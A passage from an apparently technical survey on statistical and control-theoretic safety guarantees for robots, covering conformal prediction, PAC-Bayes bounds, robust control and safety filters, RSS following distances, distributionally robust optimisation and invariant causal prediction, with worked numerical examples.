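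Ren and colleagues also tried a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the fourth and fifth options regardless of their content. In a test without the physical robot, correct plans stayed at 87%, but the system now asked for help in 86% of cases. The guarantee still holds with a bad model because people help more often. All these models date from 2023 or earlier and the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current system would ask for help.

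Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model with the conformal step in mind, and reports substantially fewer requests than with other kinds of fine-tuning. Other researchers have applied the conformal approach to multi-robot planning (*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, 2024), to translating instructions into formal logic (*ConformalNL2LTL*, 2025), and to robots that follow verbal directions (*ENCP*, 2026). Engineers also use conformal thresholds to trigger alarms, which a later section discusses.

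### Whole environments as samples

KnowNo treats a whole task as a single case. Majumdar and colleagues had earlier done something similar for entire policies, using PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). These bounds come from the study of ordinary prediction, where a model receives an input and incurs a loss. In PAC-Bayes control, the environment replaces the input, and a complete run of the robot replaces the prediction. A single loss between 0 and 1 covers everything that happens in a run, including errors that build up or a robot that drifts into unfamiliar views. Events within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the environments must be independent draws from one distribution. Engineers don't need to know that distribution, but they must be able to find out each policy's loss in each training environment, by simulation or by running the robot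 there.

The bound applies to a policy chosen partly at random. Before looking at the training environments, the engineers give every candidate policy a probability, and these probabilities form the prior. Training then shifts probability towards policies that do well, and the robot draws its policy from the result. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training environments,

expected cost in a new environment ≤ average training cost + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

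KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the probabilities from the prior. If the prior gives 50 policies equal weight and training settles on one of them, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9. A KL of 5 is like settling on one policy out of about 148. With N = 1,000, KL = 5 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75, and the square root is √(13.75/2,000), or about 0.083. A robot that crashes in 5% of its training environments would then have a guaranteed crash rate of at most 13.3% in new ones.

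The formula does not contain the number of adjustable weights in the policy, so a large network can get a useful bound as long as training does not have to move it far from the prior. Training therefore minimises the whole right-hand side, not just the training cost. The final guarantees come from a slightly tighter version of the same bound.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
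|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle among obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Simulated vehicle among obstacles | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Simulated vehicle among obstacles | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm picking up objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Real drone among obstacles | 1,000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

For the vehicle, Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true rate from 100,000 further environments. More training data hardly improved the driving but brought the guarantee much closer to the true rate. The grasping policy was a neural network, and its measured rate comes from 1,000 objects not used in training. A network they trained without the KL term succeeded on 78.0% of new objects and had no guarantee, so the term seems to have improved performance as well as making the proof possible.

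The drone result is weaker evidence than it looks. The 75-gram aircraft has no sensor for obstacles, so a motion-capture system tracked it and the obstacles, and a computer worked out what a depth sensor would have measured. More importantly, the guarantee does not cover these flights, because it applies to environments drawn from the simulator and the flights took place in a netted room with real air. The 18 successes in 20 flights are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. The flights do suggest that the simulator was good enough for this purpose.

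The gap between guarantee and performance depends heavily on the prior, and later work has concentrated on improving the prior. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) trains a policy in two phases, with a fresh set of environments for the second, because the prior must not depend on the environments used to compute the bound. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses generative models to produce artificial environments for building a prior when real environments are scarce. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that robotics researchers now use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify policies and to train them, and stresses that the guarantee depends on the statistical properties of the process that generates the data.

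### Averages and particular situations

All of these guarantees are averages over situations, so they may not hold in the particular situation that a person relying on the robot faces. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. The guarantee for the runway aircraft had the same weakness, because it could hold even if every rainy run failed.

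People would prefer conditional coverage, meaning at least 90% coverage for every individual input. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this for all distributions. The proof resembles the pairing argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems. It uses a small set of similar camera images, so rare that the training data almost certainly contain none of them. It then compares the actual world with one where the only difference is that the correct answers for these images are spread evenly between −M and M metres. The training data almost always look alike in the two worlds, so the method produces the same ranges. To be right 90% of the time in the altered world, the ranges for these images must cover 90% of the interval on average, a length of 1.8M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, their average length must be infinite.

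When the number of possible answers is limited, the sets are finite but almost as useless as infinite ones. In the altered world, any one of KnowNo's five options could be correct for some rare kind of scene. For 85% coverage in every scene, the set would have to include each option at least 85% of the time. The average set would then contain at least 4.25 of the five options, and the robot would ask for help almost constantly.

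A natural compromise is to require 90% coverage within every group of situations that makes up at least 10% of the total. Barber and colleagues point out that ordinary conformal prediction achieves this with an overall error rate of 1%. If a group that makes up a tenth of all cases had more than 10% errors, it alone would raise the total above 1%. But with 99 calibration scores, this lower error rate moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the largest, and protecting groups of 1% would take at least 999 scores. They prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of a given size under every distribution.

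The result is less discouraging if engineers can name the groups in advance. They can calibrate separately for rain and for dry weather, so that each has its own threshold and guarantee. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls coverage for chosen groups perhaps the simplest way to relax the requirement. Each group needs enough labelled cases, at least nine for 90% coverage. More fundamentally, engineers have to think of the group. If they don't separate wet leaves from other wet ground, a robot that always slips on wet leaves can still satisfy the guarantee for rain.

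Recent work looks for guarantees stronger than those for a few groups but weaker than those for every single input. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, let the error rate vary between neighbourhoods of inputs and limit its overall size. Their main version limits the root mean square of these local error rates instead of the plain average. An average of 10% allows a tenth of all neighbourhoods to have an error rate of 100%, while a root mean square of 10% allows at most a hundredth, because squaring gives large error rates more weight. This guarantee is exact for finite samples and requires no knowledge of the distribution, but it doesn't show which neighbourhoods have high error rates.

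Stronger assumptions can make coverage at individual inputs possible. Tibshirani and colleagues contrast the impossibility result with the prediction interval of ordinary linear regression, which has exact coverage at every input. That interval assumes a straight-line relation with normally distributed errors of constant variance, so observations anywhere on the line provide information about every other point. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) assumes only that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, and calibrates mainly on nearby cases. The error in local coverage then shrinks roughly like (ln n/n) raised to the power s/(2s + d), where n is the number of cases, d is the number of input dimensions and s measures smoothness. With s = 1 and 10,000 cases, this is about 0.17 for two dimensions and 0.56 for ten, apart from a constant factor.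 A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so smoothness alone helps little there. The paper keeps average coverage as its main guarantee for similar reasons.

How much this objection matters depends on how serious the failures are. An average is close to what the owner of a parcel-sorting robot wants to know, because each mistake does about the same harm. But if an aircraft would leave the runway every time it snowed, a guarantee about its average performance over the year's weather is the wrong one, even if the proof is rigorous.

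### When deployments are not random draws

The other major objection is that exchangeability is often false. Engineers collect data in the places and seasons that suit them, and customers then use the robot somewhere else. Even without such a move, images from one trip resemble each other far more than they resemble images from other trips.

Statisticians can deal with similarity within a trip by counting a larger unit as one case, as Majumdar and colleagues did with environments and Ren and colleagues did with tasks. This makes the assumption more believable but leaves fewer cases. If a household robot has 80,000 calibration images from eight homes, a claim about a ninth home rests on only eight cases, which is too few for any useful threshold at a 10% error rate.

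Engineers can also sometimes make exchangeability true. A company with 5,000 warehouses could choose 99 of them at random, calibrate its robots there and then install one in another warehouse, also chosen at random. The guarantee would then hold whatever the warehouses were like. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could collect its calibration data in the home where it will work. But random selection protects against differences between places much better than against changes over time, because engineers can't collect next winter's data in advance, and a warehouse's shelves may change after calibration.

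If only the frequencies of inputs change, which is called covariate shift, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Ryan Tibshirani and three colleagues adapted conformal prediction to this case in 2019. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a common framework for conformal prediction and several of its extensions.

Suppose it rains in 10% of the calibration conditions but in 50% of the conditions where the robot will work. Among the 99 calibration cases, 89 are dry and 10 are rainy, and every rainy score is higher than every dry one. The ordinary threshold, the 90th smallest score, is then the lowest rainy score. A new rainy case has one chance in 11 of scoring below it, so coverage after deployment is about 55% instead of 90%.

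To correct this, the engineers weight each case by the new frequency of its kind of input divided by the old frequency. Rainy cases get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and dry ones 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In the original rank argument, each of the 100 scores was equally likely to belong to the new case. Now the probability is proportional to the weight, so any given rainy score is nine times as likely to be the new one as any given dry score. The engineers add up the weights, starting from the lowest score, until they reach 90% of the total. The total includes the new case's weight, but the running sum does not, because the new score might be the highest. In this example, they stop at the 98th smallest score. Coverage is then 9 in 11 in rain and 100% in dry weather. The average is about 91%, which meets the promised 90%, but coverage in rain alone still falls short.

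Engineers need to know the weights for this calculation. For rain, they may be able to get them from weather records. For camera images, they have to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. This requires images from the new location, and errors in the estimated weights can reduce coverage. The method also assumes that the relation between input and correct output has not changed. If the icy-path robot records only temperature, every weight is 1 after its move to the humid region, so the correction changes nothing even if the paths are now icy every day.

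Reweighting also requires the old data to include every kind of input found in the new conditions. The runway network had no rainy images, so computing the weight for rain would mean dividing by zero. Rare inputs are nearly as big a problem. If only one of the 99 calibration cases is rainy, and rain goes from 1% to 50% of conditions, a new rainy case carries a third of the total weight. The running sum then can't reach 90%, so the method returns every possible answer.

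Other statistical methods, covered in later sections, adjust the threshold as errors occur or test whether the distribution has changed, but both need data from the new conditions. Before deployment, an engineer may not know how common rain will be but may be confident that its frequency will not exceed some limit. A guarantee can then cover the worst case within that limit. Control engineers have traditionally taken this approach.

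## Assuming that change stays within stated bounds

Control engineers usually assume a limit on the strength of wind gusts rather than try to predict the next one, and they design a controller that is safe for every sequence of gusts within that limit. The proof doesn't depend on how likely any gust is, so the guarantee still holds if the frequency and order of gusts change completely after deployment. This approach can provide the strongest guarantee from the first section, that the robot is safe in every run. But the limit must hold wherever the robot goes, and the robot must always act as if the worst case might come next.

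### A cart near a wall

Suppose a warehouse cart moves along a straight track towards a wall, 10 metres from its starting point. Once a second, the controller commands a move of at most 1 metre. Because of wheel slip and an uneven floor, the actual move can differ from the command by up to 10 centimetres:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with −0.1 ≤ wₜ ≤ 0.1

Here p is the position in metres, u is the commanded move and w is the disturbance. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is the disturbance set. Sinha and colleagues likewise assume that the disturbances to the taxiing aircraft's motion always lie in a known, bounded set.

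The reachable set at a given time contains every position the cart could have at that time. If the cart is at 9 metres and makes three moves of 0.3 metres without measuring its position in between, it will be between 9.2 and 9.4 metres after the first move, between 9.4 and 9.8 after the second, and between 9.6 and 10.2 after the third. The plan has the cart stop 10 centimetres short of the wall, but the cart may still hit it. Longer plans have wider reachable sets.

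Feedback stops this growth. Let e be the cart's deviation from its planned position, and suppose the controller corrects half of it at each step. The next deviation is then e/2 + w. If e is at most 20 centimetres in either direction, the next deviation is at most 10 + 10 = 20 centimetres, so a cart that starts within 20 centimetres of its planned position always stays within that distance. Engineers call the interval from −20 to 20 centimetres a robust invariant set, because no permitted disturbance can move the deviation outside it.

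Model predictive control plans several moves ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. The robust version leaves room for the deviations by planning with stricter limits than the real ones, a method called constraint tightening. For the cart, the planner treats the wall as if it stood at 9.8 metres. Corrections can take up to 10 centimetres per step, so the plan may use only 90 centimetres of the permitted metre. Each plan must also end in a state where the robot can remain safe indefinitely, because otherwise there might be no safe plan at a later step. The cart can stop, but such a state is harder to find for an aircraft in flight.

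So far, the controller has had the cart's exact position. If the position estimate can be wrong by 30 centimetres, half of that error enters each correction. The invariant set then grows to 50 centimetres on either side (25 from the old deviation, 15 from the estimate and 10 from the slip), and the planner must treat the wall as if it were at 9.5 metres. Sinha and colleagues explain that robust controllers with imperfect measurements typically work this way and that they depend on an estimator whose errors always stay within known bounds.

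### Safety filters

Such guarantees are hard to prove for a large neural network that outputs the commands directly. Engineers can instead put a safety filter between the network and the motors. The filter lets safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the closest safe alternative.

One type of filter uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is negative wherever the robot is unsafe. For the cart, h can be the distance to the wall. The filter permits a command only if h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(current state), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.2, a cart 5 metres from the wall may move at most 1 metre closer in the next step, and a cart 1 metre away may move at most 20 centimetres closer, so the cart slows down as it approaches and h never becomes negative. To check the condition, the filter needs a model that predicts the next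 state from the current state and the command. If the model is inexact, the filter also needs a bound on the model's error. Engineers must also choose h so that some available command always satisfies the condition. Distance alone would not work for a fast vehicle with weak brakes, because once the vehicle is close to the wall, no command can stop it in time.

To build a filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, engineers work backwards from a collision to find the set of all states from which the worst permitted disturbances could force one, whatever the controller did. The network controls the robot outside this set, and the filter takes over at the edge. Suppose a heavier cart brakes at 2.5 m/s² on a level floor, and slopes can reduce this by up to 0.5 m/s². At 4 m/s it needs up to 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop, so at that speed every position less than 4 metres from the wall belongs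 to the set. An engineer who forgot about slopes would calculate 3.2 metres, and the cart could hit the wall. The method needs equations of motion and disturbance bounds for all states the robot might reach. The usual computation also grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show the importance of the model with simulations in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*. They added filters to twelve cruise-control policies, eleven of them learned, and varied the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the actuator that drives and brakes the car. A run was safe if the gap to the car in front never fell below 3 metres plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. A barrier filter with one model of the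 car kept 1,785 of 2,400 runs safe. One that enforced the same condition for eight different models kept 2,375 safe. None of the runs ended in a collision. However, the eight models included every combination of mass, slope and actuator strength that occurred in the tests, so the experiment shows the value of a correct bound but not how to find one. The filters also received the exact state from the simulator. Sinha and colleagues write that existing safety filters assume either this or an estimate of known accuracy.

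### A following distance with a proof

The same reasoning gives a rule for how far a self-driving car should stay behind the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of driving rules they developed at the company Mobileye. They assume that the lead car never brakes harder than b_lead. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it accelerates by at most a, and it then brakes by at least b_own. If the rear car drives at speed v_r and the lead car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is

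v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v_f²/(2b_lead)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating by up to 2 m/s² during that time. If it then brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes by at most 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The table shows how the result depends on the braking assumptions. The last column shows how many cars can pass per hour if each is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap.

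| Own braking, at least | Lead braking, at most | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 2.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 73 m | 920 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

The car's own braking matters most here. If the car keeps a gap of 40 metres but can brake at only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the stationary lead car at about 13 m/s.

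To prove that the rule works, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the rear car to start its response as soon as the gap falls to the safe distance. That distance is defined so that the car can then brake to a stop without a collision. If the gap becomes safe again before the car has stopped, the car may drive on normally, and the same argument applies the next time the gap gets too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car following RSS will not cause an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from steering into it. They add that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly. They acknowledge that if the lead car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

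Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the formula in a project with Mobileye's parent company, Intel, and found that it can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the lead car might, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s when the lead car brakes at 2 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula allows a gap of zero, but the rear car gains about 1.3 metres on the lead car before slowing to the same speed. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula for these cases.

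### Who chooses the numbers

IEEE 2846, a standard issued in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers which assumptions a self-driving car's safety model must include. An overview by IEEE (2022) lists them for several common driving situations. When the car follows another vehicle, the designers need a bound on how hard that vehicle may brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, they need bounds on its acceleration, braking and response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed, response time and how quickly the pedestrian may change direction. The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

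This makes the assumptions explicit, but designers still have to find the numbers. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. The overview found only two regulatory precedents at the time. Germany allowed manufacturers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE (2024) has since published a companion document, IEEE 3321, with methods for choosing and validating values.

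Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the numbers. Manufacturers have an interest in short gaps between cars, and they may also choose numbers that are incompatible. If one manufacturer assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 6 m/s², and another sells cars that brake at 9 m/s², their cars may collide even if both safety models are reasonable. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another.

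The numbers could also come from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) sets each bound at the most extreme value observed in almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². With this bound and the other values from the first row of the table, even the corrected formula gives a gap of only about 1.5 metres at the campus speed limit of 50 km/h. A gap that short would be disastrous if the car in front made an emergency stop, which no driver happened to do during the recording.

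A bound from data also depends on the previous section's assumption of exchangeability. If the next case is exchangeable with those 328, the chance that it exceeds the largest of them is at most 1 in 329. The recordings don't support that figure for a motorway, or for the same campus on an icy morning. Bounds from physics are better supported, but engineers still need to know which facts limit braking. Koopman and colleagues note that the friction coefficient between tyre and road can exceed 1 for some materials, so a strict proof would have to restrict which tyres people may fit.

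### The price of caution

Bounds that cover every possible condition can make a robot useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for different combinations of braking ability. The distances ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. If every car kept the longest distance, a lane would carry only about 120 cars an hour.

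Even a very long gap between cars may not prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the lead car slides through the bottom and part of the way up the far side. The car behind reaches the ice and slides down, and the lead car then slides back into it. RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, but neither car can brake on the ice.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own bounds and proof. One set might cover dry, level roads and another icy hills. In their calculations, a car that brakes at 0.6 to 1.0 g needs a gap of about 40 metres at 25 m/s behind a car that brakes at up to 1.0 g. It would keep the much longer gaps only on ice. The car can also switch sets in advance, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof for each set is still valid, but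 the car now has to identify which set it is in. If it classifies an icy road as dry, it will keep a gap that was proved safe only for dry roads.

Recent work adjusts the bounds continuously. *SafeCast* (2025) infers the RSS parameters from how nearby road users have been moving, to reduce unnecessary caution. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts them to the driving context with a vision-language model, a neural network that processes both images and text. Such methods should help with ordinary variation in traffic and weather. But a car may be able to brake much harder in an emergency than its past movements show, and the vision-language model that adjusts the bounds may itself fail in unfamiliar conditions.

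Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive filter that updates its safety margin from recent prediction errors and drops models that fit badly. It kept 2,262 of 2,400 runs safe, compared with 2,375 for a filter that always enforced all eight models and many fewer for a filter with one model. In a separate comparison, the adaptive filter used 21% less computing time than the eight-model filter but kept 161 of 180 runs safe, while the eight-model filter kept 170 safe. A well-chosen fixed margin did about as well as the adaptive one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee does not automatically extend to the online updates.

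### Bounding the change in a distribution

Statisticians can apply the same idea to probabilities. In distributionally robust optimisation, engineers choose the policy with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution within a given distance of the training distribution P. In symbols, they minimise

max E_Q[loss], over all distributions Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ r

The radius r plays the part of the limit on the wind.

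If the distance is total variation, the probability of any event can differ by at most r between P and Q. With r = 0.05, a policy that fails in 1% of cases under P therefore fails in at most 6% (1% + 5%) under any permitted Q. The bound is tight if there are situations in which the policy always fails, because 5% of the probability can shift to them from situations in which it succeeds. Zhou and colleagues use the same step to show that a shift of size ε lowers the coverage of a conformal prediction by at most ε, so a 90% guarantee falls to 85% with this radius.

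For a plain failure rate, the worst case adds the same 5 points to every policy with such situations, so the radius affects the guarantee but not the choice between those policies. With graded losses, the radius can affect both. Suppose one delivery policy takes 10 minutes in any weather, and another takes 8 minutes when it is dry and 30 when it rains. If it rains 5% of the time in training, the second policy averages 9.1 minutes and looks better. A radius of 0.1 allows rain up to 15% of the time, which raises the second policy's worst-case average to 11.3 minutes, so the first policy is the robust choice.

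Choosing the radius r is difficult. Sinha and colleagues write in their 2022 paper that it is often unclear how large these sets of distributions should be, and they call on roboticists who work on applications to address the question. Engineers can't determine r from the training data, because it describes how much conditions will change after that data is collected. For the runway network, which had no training images of rain, a move to a place where it rains 20% of the time is a shift of at least 0.2. The guarantee would then allow a failure rate of at least 20%, which would not be overcautious given how the aircraft behaved in rain.

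Engineers can guarantee a much lower failure rate if they can specify what will change. Suppose a robot fails in 0.5% of dry runs and 10% of rainy ones. If it rained in 5% of its training runs, its overall failure rate was about 1%. If the only change is that rain becomes more common, occurring in up to 20% of runs, the failure rate is at most 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%. A total-variation radius of 0.15 allows the same increase in rain, but it also allows every other change of that size, so it guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 16%. The 2.4% limit requires the failure rate within each type of weather to stay the same.

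Sinha and colleagues report that researchers often avoid choosing a radius by protecting performance on subpopulations of the training data, much as conformal prediction can protect groups. Subpopulations are easier to interpret than a distance between distributions, but this approach covers only new mixtures of situations already in the training data.

### Errors that the bound leaves out

A controller can be well protected against one kind of error but extremely sensitive to another. The classic example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for a linear system with normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost. It estimates the system's state from noisy measurements and computes its commands from the estimate. Its stability margins describe how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller's corrections start to increase errors.

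Engineers already knew that the version with exact knowledge of the state had good margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) cites 6 decibels of gain and 60 degrees of phase, so the system stays stable even if, for example, the actuator is half as strong as in the model. The paper shows that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The controlled system can be stable only if

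1 + (1 − m)df > 0

where d and f are the gains of the optimal estimator and the optimal controller. If both are 10, an actuator 1% stronger than the model makes the system unstable. If both are 100, a difference of 0.01% is enough. The gain f rises when engineers put more weight on small deviations, and d rises when they assume stronger random disturbances. Assuming more noise may seem cautious, but in this example it makes the system more sensitive to errors in the model. A discrete-time version in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) tolerates an actuator only 0.07% stronger or about 2% weaker than expected.

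Doyle showed that no fixed margin holds for all LQG controllers, but this does not imply that all of them are fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error a particular LQG controller can tolerate, and the amount depends on the system. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) adds that in discrete time, which is how digital controllers operate, no uniform margin exists even when the controller knows the exact state.

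Doyle's result is both a warning for robust control and an argument for it. The LQG controller fails because its design accounts for noise but places no bound on errors in the model. Robust methods add such a bound, and they work for the errors that engineers have thought to include. LQG still has this problem in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designed LQG controllers for a detector at the LIGO observatory, and every one that beat the current hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had poor phase margins. The paper therefore combines LQG with a robust method that lets engineers set the margins. For barrier functions, *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear controller satisfies the safety constraints and also has certified gain and phase margins.

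Changes in camera images are much harder to bound usefully. Engineers could, for example, limit how much each pixel may change, but rain alters most of the pixels in a picture of a runway. A limit loose enough to include rain would probably also include pictures in which the centreline is missing or in the wrong place, and no controller could steer safely by those. A much tighter limit would make a proof possible, but the proof would not cover rain.

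The alternative is to bound the error of the network's estimate, as for the cart, but Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can model images from first principles the way engineers model simpler sensors. Some researchers instead learn how the error varies with the robot's position and assume that it varies smoothly. This requires each position to keep producing the same image, so a change in the weather invalidates the bound.

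IEEE 2846 avoids the problem because it explicitly excludes perception errors from its scope. Sinha and colleagues recognize that the error bound may fail, and their controller keeps a fallback plan in case it does. Without such a plan, engineers who want to rely on a network in new weather need some reason to believe that what it learned in clear weather still applies.

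## Assuming that what was learned carries over

Researchers offer two reasons to expect that what a robot learned will carry over. Some look for causal relations, which they expect to stay the same when the surroundings change. Others train on data so varied that most of what the robot meets in a new place will usually resemble something in the data. Both groups have to make an assumption, because training data alone do not constrain the labels of unseen inputs.

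### Causes that stay the same

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that identifies objects by what is behind them. Cooking items usually appear in kitchens, so the background is a good clue, but it misleads the robot when someone leaves a pan on a sofa. Suppose the training images come from two homes, and the robot extracts two features from each image, whether the object is pan-shaped and whether a kitchen is behind it.

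| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects shaped like a pan | 50% | 30% |
| Going by shape is right | 80% | 80% |
| Going by background is right | 95% | 85% |

With equally many images from each home, ordinary training produces a model that calls an object a pan whenever a kitchen is behind it, whatever the object's shape. This rule is right 90% of the time in training. In a third home, where pans are everywhere except in the kitchen, it might be right only 20% of the time, while going by shape could still be right 80% of the time.

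Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose a way to find the more durable clue. If a set of features consists of exactly the direct causes of the answer, the probability of each answer given those features stays the same when anything except the answer itself changes. Here the answer is a person's judgement of what the object is, which depends on its shape and not on the room. The method tests whether each subset of the features has the same relation to the answer in all training environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns only the features common to all the remaining subsets.

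Two features have four subsets. Background alone fails because an object with a kitchen behind it is a pan 95% of the time in home A but 78% in home B. Shape and background together also fail. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, a pan-shaped object in a kitchen is a pan 99% of the time in home A and 96% in home B. The empty subset, which ignores both features, fails because pans make up 50% of the objects in one home and 38% in the other. Only shape passes, since a pan-shaped object is a pan 80% of the time in both homes, so the method returns shape.

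The empty subset determines how the training homes must differ. If half the objects in both homes were pan-shaped, pans would make up half the objects in both, and the empty subset would pass. Because that subset contains no features, the method would return nothing. Differences in how pans are stored are enough to rule out the background, but to identify shape as a cause, the engineers also need homes that differ in how common pan-shaped objects are. With a single home, every subset passes trivially, so the method never returns anything.

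Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature the method returns is a true cause, where α is the error rate of the tests. This is because the method returns only features that all the passing subsets share, so it can return a false cause only if the true set of causes fails its test, which happens with probability at most α. The theorem does not guarantee that the method will find all the causes, or any of them.

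Finding all the causes places stricter conditions on the environments. For linear relations with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues show that it is enough to have, for each feature, an environment in which someone has changed that feature alone, either by fixing it at an unusual value or by altering its noise. A single additional environment can also be enough if the noise in all the features changes there at once, by random and unrelated amounts. In some causal structures, changing one well-placed cause is enough. But the causes must produce the answer in the same way in every environment, a condition that the delivery drone's worn motors would break. The basic method also assumes that no hidden factors influence the answer.

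### From the training homes to a new one

These results concern the homes in the training data. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) address new homes in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They consider all environments in which the invariant features keep their relation to the answer, however much everything else changes. They show that no rule has a smaller worst-case error over these environments than the best rule that uses only the invariant features.

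To see why, take any rule that also uses the background, and any home in which shape keeps its meaning. Imagine a second home with the same objects, each placed in a room chosen at random. The background carries no information there, so the rule can't do better than going by shape, which works exactly as well as in the first home. The rule that uses the background therefore makes at least as large an error in the second home, which is also permitted, as the shape rule makes in the first.

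For the pan robot, this guarantees 80% accuracy in every home where shape keeps its meaning, however much the backgrounds change. A bound on the size of the shift, like those in the previous section, could not provide that. But someone still has to assume that shape keeps its meaning in the new home, and a child's toy kitchen full of pan-shaped objects would break that assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can test the invariance across the training environments, but not in an environment they have no data from. They believe that nothing nontrivial can be said about new environments without an assumption of this type.

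The guarantee also means lower accuracy in some homes. Relying on the background is more accurate in any home where it is right more than 80% of the time, including both training homes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a similar trade-off in a linear example, where the strength of an unreliable clue varies at random between environments. If the strength averages zero, ignoring the clue gives a lower average error over new environments. Otherwise, ignoring it is certain to do so only if the strength varies enough. An engineer who expects ordinary kitchens may reasonably keep using the background.

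### When nobody can list the features

Testing every subset of features is feasible for a handful of measured quantities, such as a drone's battery voltage, propeller speed and load. Thirty features, however, have more than a billion subsets. Camera images are harder still, because they give the robot pixels rather than separate features such as shape.

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way round this called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The network learns its own features, but a single classifier using those features must be the best possible in every training environment. A classifier that relied on the background would fail this condition, because the best use of the background differs between homes A and B.

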